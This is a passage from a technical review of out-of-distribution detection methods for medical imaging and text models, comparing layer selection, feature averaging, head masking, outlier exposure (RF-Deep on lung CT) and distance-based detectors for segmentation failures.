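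With fewer than 1,000 familiar brain images, the choice of layers depended heavily on the number of histogram bins, and changing that number changed AUROC on the CT scans by up to 19.3 percentage points. Rai and colleagues therefore average the entropy over histograms with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. They consider every set of up to four layers that includes the last layer, which gives 232 candidates for a 12-layer network. The table shows AUROC.

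| Model and test | Last layer only | Entropy, 16 bins | Entropy, averaged over bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, near-OOD | 50.5% | 29.1% | 54.6% |
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, far-OOD | 84.3% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, near-OOD | 55.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, far-OOD | 8.6% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, near-OOD | 52.7% | 32.1% | 36.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, far-OOD | 46.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
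| BioMedCLIP, brain, near-OOD | 90.4% | 50.0% | 97.3% |
| BioMedCLIP, brain, far-OOD | 49.0% | 60.7% | 100.0% |

The averaged entropy worked very well on brain images and far-OOD tissue, but not on near-OOD tissue. Its AUROC there was 36.4%, which means that OOD images usually scored as more familiar than in-distribution images. Reversing the score would help, but an engineer without OOD examples wouldn't know to do so.

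Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) questioned the entropy criterion in *CLASP*. On the tissue data with UniMedCLIP, they found only a weak relationship between a set's entropy and its near-OOD AUROC. This is plausible because entropy describes only familiar images. A layer that gave every image the same score would have the lowest possible entropy, zero, but could not distinguish OOD images from familiar ones.

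Their method, also called CLASP, changes the choice of layers and the score. It starts with the last layer and ranks the others by conditional mutual information, which measures how much a layer's similarities to the sentences reveal about the last layer's image features beyond what the layers already ranked reveal. It then sets the number of layers to keep by checking which ones add new variation that remains stable when part of the familiar data is removed.

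CLASP then keeps the similarity between every selected layer and every sentence, instead of only the best match, so it can distinguish the image with cosines of 0.3 from the one with cosines of 0.1. It appends 32 numbers that summarise the image features and computes one Mahalanobis distance with a shrunken covariance matrix.

On near-OOD tissue with UniMedCLIP, CLASP reached an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 54.6% for the averaged entropy method. Most of the gain probably comes from the new score, because CLASP still reached 80.3% when Islam and colleagues ranked the layers by entropy and changed nothing else. The Mahalanobis distance on image features alone reached 80.5%, and with BioMedCLIP it beat CLASP (73.0% against 70.6%). On chest X-rays with unfamiliar findings, CLASP with UniMedCLIP reached only 65.4%.

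The comparison with the entropy method is not fully controlled. CLASP's tissue results for that method are identical to those of Rai and colleagues, but its result for the last layer alone is 47.3%, while theirs is 50.5%, so the set-ups probably differed.

The finding that earlier layers hold useful evidence still stands. CLASP selected layers 3, 8 and 12 for tissue, and AUROC fell to 78.7% when a different ranking selected layers 11 and 12. Averaging over bins still makes the entropy estimate more stable, but it can't make entropy a better predictor of detection. The exact layers may matter less than their spread. When Islam and colleagues repeated the selection ten times with about 80% of the familiar tissue images, they got the same three layers only half the time, yet AUROC stayed close to 87%.

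### Averaging over tokens and layers

A detector must also read the right part of the input. For images, the GL-MCM variant adds a term for local patches to the matching score. This reduced FPR95 from 42.3% to 35.3% in the ImageNet test with CLIP, but barely changed AUROC on near-OOD tissue with UniMedCLIP. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan instead crop lung scans around the supposed tumour.

Detectors for text usually read the class token of the last layer. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, 2023) found that the last layer is rarely the best, and that the best layer changes with the OOD dataset.

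Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid the choice by averaging everything. If h_(l,i) is the vector of token i after layer l, their feature vector for a text with n tokens in a network with L layers is

z = (1/L) Σ_l (1/n) Σ_i h_(l,i)

Averaging over layers gives more weight to the early layers' updates, because each layer adds its update to the vectors it receives. In a base-size model, the first layer's update is present in all 12 outputs, while the last layer's is present in only one. If we ignore the rescaling between layers, the first update has a weight of 1 in the average and the last has a weight of 1/12.

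The table shows results for the Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned RoBERTa. The AUROC column uses film reviews from SST-2 as the familiar data and newsgroup posts as the OOD data. The FPR95 column averages over four familiar datasets, each tested against several OOD datasets.

| Tokens | Layers | AUROC, reviews / newsgroups | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Last | 90.5% | 17.4% |
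| All | Last | 93.2% | 14.8% |
| Class token | All | 94.3% | 13.3% |
| All | All | 99.99% | 3.1% |

The gain was mainly on covariate shift. With SST-2 as the familiar data and the longer IMDB reviews as the OOD data, AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6%. It rose only from 83.4% to 83.8% with unfamiliar news topics, and from 97.6% to 97.9% with unfamiliar CLINC requests. The accuracy of a probe for sentence length also rose, from 48.6% to 91.3%. Averaging thus recovers information that fine-tuning had made harder to read from the last layer's class token. Unlike GNOME, it doesn't require a second, frozen network.

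Chen, Bi and colleagues also searched for the best combination of layers on the test data. The best one used seven layers and was only 0.3 percentage points better than using every layer.

### Masking attention heads

A transformer layer computes attention several times in parallel, with separate queries, keys and values. Each of these parallel computations is called an attention head. Constantinou, Ioannides and colleagues (2026), in *Out of distribution detection with attention head masking for multimodal document classification*, switch off some heads, because a few may dominate the features without helping to separate familiar from OOD documents. Their method needs only familiar data:

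1. Generate random masks, each of which sets the attention weights of some heads in every layer to zero.
2. For each mask, compute the features of the training documents and of held-out familiar documents, and measure how similar each held-out document is to its nearest training documents.
3. Keep the masks with the highest similarity, average each document's features over them, and compute the Mahalanobis distance.

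The table shows FPR95 for LayoutLMv3, a transformer that processes a document's text, layout and image together, and for RoBERTa. "Averaging" means averaging over all tokens and layers.

| Model and test (familiar / unfamiliar) | Class token | Class token with masks | Averaging | Averaging with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3, scanned documents / advertisements | 15.5% | 7.1% | 37.5% | 26.7% |
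| LayoutLMv3, financial documents / résumés | 12.2% | 9.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| LayoutLMv3, financial documents / scanned documents | 54.1% | 52.2% | 35.3% | 30.2% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 / other text | 87.1% | 86.3% | 36.4% | 23.7% |
| RoBERTa, newsgroups / film reviews | 19.7% | 17.1% | 57.2% | 51.2% |

Masking helped in every row, but choosing the masks carefully added little. On SST-2, even random masks reduced FPR95 from 36.4% to 26.2%. Monte Carlo dropout, an older method that switches off random neurons and averages the results, beat head masking on both SST-2 (16.7%) and newsgroups (42.5%). Combining the two methods gave the lowest rates, 8.4% and 30.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over altered versions of the network. Each extra mask requires another pass through the model.

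Averaging over tokens and layers was much less reliable in tests by Constantinou and colleagues. With newsgroups as the familiar data, it raised FPR95 from 19.7% to 57.2%, whereas Chen, Bi and colleagues report a fall from 15.8% to 1.4%. Both groups' tests included the same two collections of film reviews as OOD data, so the OOD data can't explain the difference. Constantinou and colleagues discarded trained models whose classes were poorly separated, and this or another difference in training may have contributed.

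### Choosing layers with known outliers

Choosing the layers that best detect a few OOD examples tunes the detector to those examples, as the square and the ring showed. It can also distort comparisons between detectors. In Gutbrod and colleagues' medical benchmarks, the best detector overall was Lee and colleagues' weighted sum over layers, with weights fitted on validation data that included OOD images. The distance from the penultimate layer alone ranked fourth. Some of the weighted sum's advantage may therefore come from the OOD images rather than the additional layers.

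*Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) presents Voyager, a method that trains a small network to choose a set of CLIP's layers for each image. The network is trained on familiar images and substitutes for OOD images, and the paper measures how much the choice of substitutes matters. With ImageNet as the familiar data and a base-size vision transformer, average FPR95 was 18.9% when the substitutes were web photographs of related but different things, 23.7% with the best alternative dataset, 26.7% with crops of familiar images and 27.4% with synthetic images.

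Without using OOD examples, Darrin and colleagues compute an anomaly score at every layer and fit an ordinary anomaly detector to the vectors of scores from in-distribution texts. This detector can flag an input whose scores form an unusual pattern across layers, even if no single score is extreme. Across 186 pairs of datasets, the method performed comparably to the best layer chosen with knowledge of the OOD data.

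An engineer who uses OOD examples to choose layers should test the detector on a different kind of anomaly. For example, an engineer who chose layers using X-rays that show pacemakers could test the detector on X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner.

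## Learning from a few known outliers in lung cancer CT

Besides choosing layers, an engineer can use known OOD examples to train the detector, which is called outlier exposure. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan applied it to the lung tumour model that found tumours in kidney scans. Their detector, RF-Deep, takes features from the model's Swin transformer and passes them to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. As few as 20 lung cancer scans and 20 scans of another kind were enough to train the forest.

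RF-Deep beat every other detector in the main comparison. However, the familiar scans and each kind of unfamiliar scan came from different data collections, so the forest may have learned to recognise collections instead of diseases.

### Training with outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained neural networks with an additional dataset of outliers. They wanted the networks to learn from these outliers how to detect other anomalies that were absent from training. In a slightly simplified form, the training objective given in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) is

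E[L(f(x), y)] + λ · E[L_OE(f(x′))]

Here x is a familiar input with label y, x′ is an outlier, L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the weight of the additional loss L_OE. For a classifier, L_OE is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. If a two-class network assigns probabilities of 99% and 1% to an outlier, the average of −log p over the two classes is 2.31. The average falls to 0.69 if the network assigns 50% to each class. Training therefore makes the network less confident on outliers, which makes the softmax score better at detecting them.

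RF-Deep leaves the network unchanged and uses the outliers only to train a separate classifier. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) calls this kind of training supervised outlier exposure because it treats detection as ordinary classification between normal data and outliers. The paper reports that a few outlier images can be surprisingly useful unless the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle. On photographs of manufactured products, for example, random natural images were not very informative outliers. The difference between two lung diseases on CT can also be subtle, which is a reason to train on other CT scans instead of arbitrary images.

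### How a random forest decides

A decision tree classifies an input with a series of threshold tests, such as whether feature 65 is above 0.3. Each test sends the input down one of two branches, and the last branch gives a probability that the input is OOD.

To build a tree, an algorithm looks for the tests that best separate the training examples. A common measure is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of OOD examples in a branch. With 20 familiar and 20 OOD examples, the impurity starts at 0.5. Suppose a test puts 18 familiar and 4 OOD examples in one branch, and 2 familiar and 16 OOD examples in the other. The average impurity, weighted by branch size, falls to 0.25.

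A single tree can fit chance patterns in a small training set. A random forest reduces this problem by building each tree from a different random sample of the examples and considering only some randomly chosen features at each test. RF-Deep averages the predictions of 1,000 trees, each at most 20 tests deep. It uses 1,488 features and, with its software's default settings, considers 38 of them at each test.

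A forest is more sensitive than the Mahalanobis distance to the differences that its training outliers show, but it can miss others because it doesn't measure distance. If a tree tests whether a feature is above 5, values of 6 and 600 give the same result. A feature that doesn't help separate the training outliers may not appear in any tree, so an extreme value of that feature in a new scan might not raise the forest's score. The Mahalanobis distance would increase in both cases.

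### One scan through the pipeline

Suppose the hospital archive again sends a kidney patient's scan to the lung tumour model. RF-Deep processes it in five steps:

1. The software resamples the scan so that each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, is a cube with 1 mm sides. It also clips the intensities to between −400 and 400 Hounsfield units, the scale for CT, on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0.
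2. The segmentation model moves a window of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels over the scan, with 50% overlap, and outlines a supposed tumour.
3. RF-Deep cuts out four crops of the same size. Each contains the supposed tumour, but not necessarily at its centre.
4. The Swin transformer computes features for each crop. RF-Deep averages them over all positions at five stages: the initial patch vectors (48 features) and the four transformer stages (96, 192, 384 and 768). Together they form a vector of 1,488 numbers.
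5. The random forest gives each crop a probability of being OOD, and the average is the scan's score. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the scan.

Cropping around the supposed tumour lets the detector handle scans that cover different parts of the body. It also focuses the comparison on the region that caused the model's answer, so the rest of the scan doesn't dominate.

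Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan pretrained the transformer on 10,432 unlabelled CT scans, partly by having it fill in hidden parts of the scans. They then added a convolutional decoder, which turns the features into a tumour outline, and fine-tuned the model on 317 lung cancer scans in which radiologists had outlined the tumours. The detector adds about 0.3 seconds to the 18 seconds that segmentation takes.

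If the model outlines nothing, RF-Deep gives no score. This is harmless on a kidney scan, but it also means RF-Deep can't flag a scan when the model misses a lung cancer completely.

### Test design and main results

The familiar test data were 140 lung cancer scans from a different public collection than the 317 training scans. The two near-OOD datasets were 1,225 chest scans from a pulmonary embolism (blocked lung artery) collection and 120 chest scans of COVID-negative patients. The two far-OOD datasets were 489 scans of kidney cancer patients and 82 abdominal scans with a healthy pancreas. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan kept two more sets, from COVID-positive patients and breast cancer patients, for later testing.

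For the main results, they trained a separate forest for each OOD dataset. They repeated this over 100 random splits of the scans into training and test sets, and tested on equal numbers of familiar and OOD scans. Performance improved until the training set contained 20 scans of each kind, then levelled off. With four crops per scan, those 40 scans give 160 training vectors, although crops around the same tumour are not independent examples.

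The paper treats OOD scans as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of lung cancer scans wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector detects 95% of OOD scans. The table shows AUROC, followed by FPR95.

| Detector | Pulmonary embolism | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 88.8% / 40.0% | 89.3% / 41.6% | 95.9% / 18.1% | 93.5% / 30.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.3% / 45.1% | 84.5% / 58.5% | 99.2% / 3.1% | 99.2% / 2.8% |
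| Radiomics forest | 88.7% / 41.1% | 91.3% / 30.0% | 96.2% / 11.8% | 96.1% / 17.2% |
| RF-Deep | 95.8% / 15.2% | 93.3% / 25.5% | 100.0% / 0.1% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

RF-Deep separated the abdominal scans almost perfectly. It also had the best results on the near-OOD scans, but to detect 95% of the COVID-negative scans, it would also flag about a quarter of the lung cancer scans.

An earlier version of RF-Deep, from 2025, used a transformer pretrained with a simpler method called SimMIM. Tested on 603 scans, it had an FPR95 of 18.3% on pulmonary embolism and 27.7% on COVID-19 scans. With SimMIM, the current version has rates of 17.6% and 26.5% on a larger test, so the results changed little.

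### The margin over the next best method

On COVID-negative scans, the radiomics forest came second to RF-Deep, which had an AUROC only 2 percentage points higher and an FPR95 4.5 points lower. According to the paper's discussion, however, the maximum logit was the next best method on near-OOD scans, with RF-Deep's AUROC about 7 points higher on pulmonary embolism and 4 points higher on COVID-negative scans.

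Radiomics describes an image region with hand-designed features, such as a tumour's volume, maximum brightness or texture. One group of texture features counts how often each pair of brightness levels appears side by side. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan computed 293 radiomic features inside each outlined tumour, selected the more useful ones and trained a random forest on the same scans used to train RF-Deep.

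One version of the paper describes the confidence intervals as non-overlapping and concludes that RF-Deep is significantly better than every other method. But in the results table, the intervals for COVID-negative scans do overlap, at 89.9% to 96.0% for RF-Deep and 87.1% to 94.4% for the radiomics forest. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. Since both forests used the same 100 divisions of the data, calculating the difference in AUROC within each division would be a better test.

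The margin on COVID-negative scans also depended on the backbone. The researchers tested six backbones that differed in pretraining or size. With three, the radiomics forest had a slightly higher AUROC than RF-Deep, for example 90.7% against 90.4% with a smaller transformer. On pulmonary embolism scans, RF-Deep had the higher AUROC with all six.

They present the comparison with radiomics as a test of deep features against handcrafted ones, because both methods use the same classifier and training scans. However, the radiomics features describe only the inside of the outlined tumour, while RF-Deep's crops are almost 13 cm wide and include a lot of surrounding tissue. Some of RF-Deep's advantage may come from that context. Computing radiomics features over the same crops would help separate the two explanations.

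### The same features without outliers

To measure how much the outliers helped, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan applied the Mahalanobis distance to the same 1,488 features. They fitted a single Gaussian to the familiar scans and stabilised its covariance matrix with automatic shrinkage. The distance worked well on abdominal scans but was no better than the logit-based scores on near-OOD scans. On the held-out COVID-positive scans, its AUROC fell to 71.2%, while RF-Deep reached 94.7%.

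A covariance matrix for 1,488 features has about 1.1 million distinct entries, while four crops from each of 140 scans would provide only 560 vectors. The distance may therefore perform poorly partly because the covariance is poorly estimated. Three attempts to improve the features did not help. ReAct, which caps large feature values, lowered AUROC by about 4 points on both near-OOD sets. ASH, which removes part of the activations, lowered it by 14 points on pulmonary embolism and 8 on COVID-negative scans. X-Mahalanobis, which combines features from several layers, was slightly worse than the plain distance.

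RF-Deep differs from the Mahalanobis distance in two ways, since it learns from outliers and its forest can draw a more complicated boundary. A linear classifier trained with outliers on the same features helps separate these effects. It reached an AUROC of 92.8% on pulmonary embolism and 92.4% on COVID-negative scans, which accounts for 5.5 of the 8.5 points by which RF-Deep beat the distance on pulmonary embolism and 7.9 of the 8.8 points on COVID-negative scans. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training a classifier on outliers, and the forest's more flexible boundary adds a smaller amount.

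Training on outliers also made the detector less dependent on the backbone. Across the six versions, AUROC on pulmonary embolism ranged from 74.0% to 88.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 89.6% to 95.8% for RF-Deep. A classifier can learn from the outliers which features of a poor backbone are useful and ignore the rest. The Mahalanobis distance is computed without outliers, so it cannot select features this way.

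### What the feature analysis can show

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan used several methods to find out why RF-Deep works. One is t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a flat map. It first computes how similar each vector is to the others, giving nearly all the weight to close neighbours. A setting called perplexity, here 30, controls roughly how many neighbours count. t-SNE then moves the points until their similarities on the map match the original ones as closely as possible.

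On the t-SNE map of deep features, the abdominal scans overlapped little with the lung cancer scans, while the near-OOD scans overlapped moderately. The radiomics features separated the datasets less clearly. This agrees with the detection results, but a t-SNE map is weak evidence by itself. It preserves neighbourhoods much better than large distances, so the size of a gap between two groups means little. Groups that overlap on the map may still be separable in the full feature space. Each dataset also comes from a different source, so the scans would form the same groups if the features encoded the source instead of the disease.

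Another method, SHAP, measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction. It calculates how the prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, then averages this change over all the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 without any features, 0.7 with feature A, 0.6 with feature B and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.25. B adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.15. The two contributions add up to the full increase of 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9.

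Only a small fraction of the 1,488 features mattered consistently across the OOD datasets. Features 65, 131, 179 and 319 were important for several of them, while features 5 and 1381 mattered mainly for the abdominal scans. This supports the idea that outliers help the forest pick out the useful features from many irrelevant ones. But SHAP shows only which features the forest uses, not what they represent in the body. When several features carry the same information, SHAP can also divide the credit among them in ways that have little to do with the scans.

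If the features are numbered in the order of the stages, the four shared ones come from the first two transformer stages. This fits the results of training the forest on one stage at a time. On near-OOD scans, the first two stages each gave an AUROC of about 88% to 90%, but the best results required all the stages together. On the abdominal scans, each stage gave more than 98%. The early stages therefore contain much of the useful information, but their features are also sensitive to a change of scanner.

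Increasing the number of crops from one to four improved near-OOD detection, but further crops added little or made it worse. Crops of 128 voxels per side worked better on these scans than smaller or larger ones. These experiments show that a moderate amount of context helps, but not which part of the context is responsible. They also used the same four OOD datasets as the main results, so choosing settings from them may make those results slightly too favourable.

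Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also compared the maximum logit at the edge of each outlined tumour with its value inside. It averaged 1.13 at the edge and 3.25 inside for lung cancer scans, and 0.74 and 1.92 for pulmonary embolism scans. The model was less certain at the edges in every dataset, and they argue that this shared pattern limits how well logits can detect OOD scans.

Edges can lower the average. If 20% of a familiar tumour's voxels lie at its edge, these values give an average of 2.83, while a small tumour with 70% of its voxels at the edge averages only 1.77, closer to the pulmonary embolism average of 1.42. But leaving out the edges would probably not help, because the difference between lung cancer and pulmonary embolism scans falls from about 1.8 standard deviations with all voxels to 1.7 with interior voxels only. For COVID-negative scans, it falls from 1.8 to 1.5. The logits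 inside the supposed tumours also overlap, so uncertainty at the edges can't be the main reason these scores fail.

### Disease or dataset?

All the familiar test scans came from one collection, and each OOD dataset came from another. Collections differ in scanners, patients, contrast agents and image processing. For example, scans for suspected pulmonary embolism usually use a contrast agent timed to fill the lung arteries. A forest could identify these scans by their bright arteries without using any sign of a clot. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it gives the right answers on the test data without the understanding the task seems to require.

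Earlier work on three-dimensional scans shows that simple cues can work well. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) replaced a network's features with a histogram of a scan's intensities, then applied ordinary methods such as the Mahalanobis distance. A histogram contains no information about shape, since shuffling the voxels would not change it. The method still came second in the scan-level part of a 2022 competition for medical OOD detection.

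Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, compared the histogram method with existing detectors. Its average FPR95 was 25%, compared with 31% for the best detector designed for segmentation and 59% for the best of the others. This shows that a detector can do well on such tests without recognising any anatomy. Because their datasets were different from RF-Deep's, we can't conclude that RF-Deep relies on brightness, but a histogram would be an easy baseline to add on RF-Deep's datasets.

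To test whether RF-Deep generalises, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained one forest on the familiar scans and three OOD datasets, then evaluated it on the fourth. This setup is closer to real use than the one behind the main results, where the forest had already learned from the same kind of OOD scan. In a variant, they added training crops from other parts of the scans to make the examples more diverse. The table again shows AUROC, followed by FPR95.

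| Training outliers | Pulmonary embolism | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 95.8% / 15.2% | 93.3% / 25.5% | 100.0% / 0.1% | 100.0% / 0.0% |
| All four datasets, one forest | 93.0% / 24.1% | 91.4% / 37.3% | 99.8% / 0.7% | 99.9% / 0.5% |
| The other three datasets | 91.2% / 25.7% | 91.0% / 43.2% | 99.8% / 0.7% | 100.0% / 0.2% |
| The other three, with additional crops | 92.1% / 21.7% | 91.8% / 34.2% | 99.8% / 0.7% | 100.0% / 0.2% |

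Without examples from the test dataset, RF-Deep's advantage over the maximum logit shrank to 2.4 points of AUROC on pulmonary embolism and 1.7 on COVID-negative scans. On COVID-negative scans, its FPR95 was slightly higher than the maximum logit's (43.2% against 41.6%). The additional crops restored part of the advantage. Far-OOD detection hardly changed, but that test was easier because the forest still trained on one set of abdominal scans when the researchers held out the other.

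These results rule out the simplest shortcut, in which the forest only memorises how each OOD collection looks. But the familiar scans came from the same collection in every test, so a forest could also detect a new OOD dataset by recognising that collection's style and flagging everything else.

Similarly, RF-Deep's 94.7% on the COVID-positive scans could partly reflect the imaging style of the international project they come from. The COVID-negative scans come from the same project and were among the four datasets available for training. The breast cancer scans have a separate source, but they belong to the researchers' institution and aren't public. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan note alongside their code that nobody can reproduce the breast cancer result from public data.

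For more direct evidence, the researchers grouped the familiar lung cancer scans by scanner manufacturer, contrast agent and reconstruction kernel, which is the filter a scanner uses to turn its measurements into an image. Smooth kernels reduce noise, while sharp ones emphasise fine detail. The researchers then held out one group at a time and counted how many of its scans RF-Deep wrongly flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

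The share of false alarms stayed below 15% for manufacturer and contrast, but reached about 43% for one group of kernels. This group contained mostly smooth kernels, including those of the 317 scans used to fine-tune the segmentation model. The model segmented tumours about equally well with all three groups of kernels, so the detector flagged many scans that the model could handle.

The forest had probably learned to associate the smooth kernel with unfamiliar scans. If the remaining lung cancer scans had sharper kernels and many OOD scans had smooth ones, texture would separate the two groups in training, and a smooth scan of a lung cancer patient would look OOD. This shows that image processing can strongly affect RF-Deep's score, but not how much of its success on pulmonary embolism or COVID-negative scans depends on that processing.

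RF-Deep also failed on small lesions. Averaging over the whole crop may contribute, because a lesion 10 mm across fills only about one part in 4,000 of a crop with 128 mm sides. The failures suggest that the lesion itself somewhat influences the score, since its size should make little difference if the forest relied entirely on the general style of the crop. However, they could have another cause if small lesions are more common in scans from particular scanners.

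Two experiments could show more clearly whether RF-Deep recognises disease or the source of the scans. In the first, researchers would train the forest to separate two collections of lung cancer scans with similar tumours. If it did this about as well as it separates lung cancer from pulmonary embolism, the source alone could explain the main results. In the second, they would collect scans of both diseases from the same hospital, with the same scanner, contrast and kernel. A high AUROC on these scans would be much better evidence that RF-Deep recognises disease.

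A hospital that wants to use such a detector should take the same precaution. Training the forest on 20 of its own lung cancer scans should reduce false alarms caused by its scanners. But if the 20 outliers come from a public collection, the forest can again separate the two groups by source, so the outliers should also come from the hospital's own archive.

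## Detecting unfamiliar medical images without outlier examples

A hospital that has no examples of unfamiliar scans can fit a detector on familiar scans alone. Such a detector can't learn to recognize the style of one outlier collection instead of unfamiliarity in general, as RF-Deep's random forest may have done. But the hospital also has no examples showing which differences matter, so the detector may flag a harmless change of scanner and accept a scan on which the model fails.

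### Silent failures on lung scans

A segmentation model fails silently when it draws a wrong outline with no sign of low confidence. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in an nnU-Net that outlines signs of infection on chest CT. An nnU-Net is a convolutional network that configures itself to suit the training data. They trained it on 160 scans of COVID-19 patients from several countries and kept 39 more as familiar test scans.

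An nnU-Net processes a scan in overlapping patches. For each patch, González and colleagues took the features at the end of the encoder, the part of the network that compresses the image before a decoder draws the outline. These features, from the middle of the network, worked better than those from either end. They averaged neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 features remained, fitted one Gaussian to the training patches and computed each new patch's Mahalanobis distance from it. They then averaged the distances across a scan's patches to get the scan's score.

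The table shows the share of OOD scans that each detector accepted, followed by AUROC. Test-time augmentation flips the scan in several ways and measures how much the resulting outlines differ.

| OOD scans | Maximum softmax | Test-time augmentation | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two other chest CT collections | 84% / 61% | 77% / 74% | 4% / 96% |
| Familiar scans with simulated artefacts | 94% / 55% | 87% / 63% | 45% / 83% |
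| Familiar scans, rescaled, rotated and shifted | 89% / 56% | 72% / 61% | 24% / 89% |
| New hospital, COVID-19 | 42% / 86% | 32% / 89% | 14% / 93% |
| New hospital, other lung conditions | 62% / 87% | 28% / 95% | 18% / 92% |
| Spleen CT | 85% / 89% | 29% / 95% | 7% / 96% |
| Colon CT | 81% / 89% | 37% / 95% | 0% / 98% |

The distance had its clearest advantage on the two other chest collections, where it accepted about 3 of 70 scans. It did worst on simulated artefacts, where some of the scans it accepted had poor outlines.

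González and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the training scans. Their reported error rates imply that it flagged about 13% of the familiar test scans instead of 5%. This is expected, because they set the threshold on the same scans they used to fit the Gaussian.

The COVID-19 patients from the new hospital had the same disease as the training patients, but the detector flagged 86% of their scans, compared with 82% of the scans with other lung conditions. It therefore probably responded more to the hospital's scanners or patients than to the diagnosis. Flagging the scans with other conditions was useful, because the model's outlines were significantly worse on them. But the detector also flagged scans the model had segmented well, and it accepted familiar scans on which the model had failed because the lesions were very small. González and colleagues consider the unnecessary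 flags acceptable because doubting a correct outline does less harm than trusting a wrong one.

### Fewer dimensions for liver scans

*Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) defines OOD scans as those the model fails on, whatever their source. A scan is OOD if the model's outline of the liver has a Dice score below 95% when compared with an expert's. The Dice score is twice the volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. If both outlines contain 1,000 cubic centimetres and share 900 of them, the score is 90%.

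An earlier version, *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), tested one Swin UNETR, which combines a Swin transformer encoder with a convolutional decoder. The 2024 study added a second Swin UNETR and two nnU-Nets.

Applying the Mahalanobis distance directly to the encoder's features failed. For the first Swin UNETR, inverting the covariance matrix took about 2.6 hours and storing the inverse took 75.5 gigabytes, which corresponds to roughly 100,000 features. With only 337 training scans, the estimated variance is zero in almost all directions, apart from rounding errors. This probably explains why the average distance was 1,203 for training scans but about 1.5 billion for test scans, whether or not the model had segmented them well. The AUROC was 48%.

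Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training features vary most. If an engineer keeps only the first few, the Mahalanobis distance measures deviations in those directions alone. Like the pseudo-inverse, this avoids the directions whose variance the engineer can't estimate, but it also misses any deviation in them. Woodland and colleagues compared PCA with average pooling, which González and colleagues had used, and with UMAP, which maps the vectors to fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together.

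They also replaced the Mahalanobis distance with the distance to the k-th nearest training scan. The table shows AUROC.

| Model (failures / test scans) | Mahalanobis, all features | Mahalanobis, pooled | Mahalanobis, PCA | Nearest neighbours, all features | Nearest neighbours, pooled | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, MRI (14 / 27) | 48% | 82% | 93% | 87% | 94% | 96% |
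| Swin UNETR, larger MRI set (7 / 352) | 53% | 64% | 85% | 76% | 87% | 57% |
| nnU-Net, larger MRI set (349 / 352) | 69% | 85% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 45% |
| nnU-Net, CT (22 / 248) | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 54% | 72% |

PCA improved the Mahalanobis distance on every model and beat pooling on all three MRI models. It also cut the calculation time for the first model from 2.6 hours to about 3 seconds. Nearest neighbours on pooled features did slightly better than PCA on MRI. The best k was usually 256, with only 337 or 371 training scans, so the score mostly measured how far a scan lay from the training data as a whole rather than how many close neighbours it had.

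These AUROC values are less certain than they look. Woodland and colleagues tried many numbers of components, pooling sizes and values of k, and they report the setting with the highest AUROC on the test scans. An engineer without labelled failures couldn't choose the setting this way. The nnU-Net's 98% is also based on only three successfully segmented scans, because its other 349 scored below 95%. The second Swin UNETR had just one scan above 95%, so they lowered its threshold to 80%. The two models segmented the same scans about equally well, but the different thresholds prevent a fair comparison of the architectures.

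On CT, no distance worked well. The best, the Mahalanobis distance after UMAP, reached 68%, while the softmax score reached 72%. The CT model's Dice scores averaged 97% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so many of its 22 failures were probably only just below the threshold. Small errors at the edge of a liver can occur on ordinary scans. In the lung cancer study, trimming the features with ReAct or ASH also failed to help on CT, although neither method reduces dimensions the way PCA does.

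One patient in the first MRI test shows that unfamiliarity and failure can differ. The patient had a large tumour and was missing parts of the liver, and all six of their scans scored unusually high on both distances, but the model's Dice scores on these scans varied widely. Monte Carlo dropout, used here to measure how much the altered networks' outputs differ, separated successes from failures perfectly on the same 27 scans. However, it required a model trained with dropout, so it can't be added to every finished model.

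### Image brightness as a competitor

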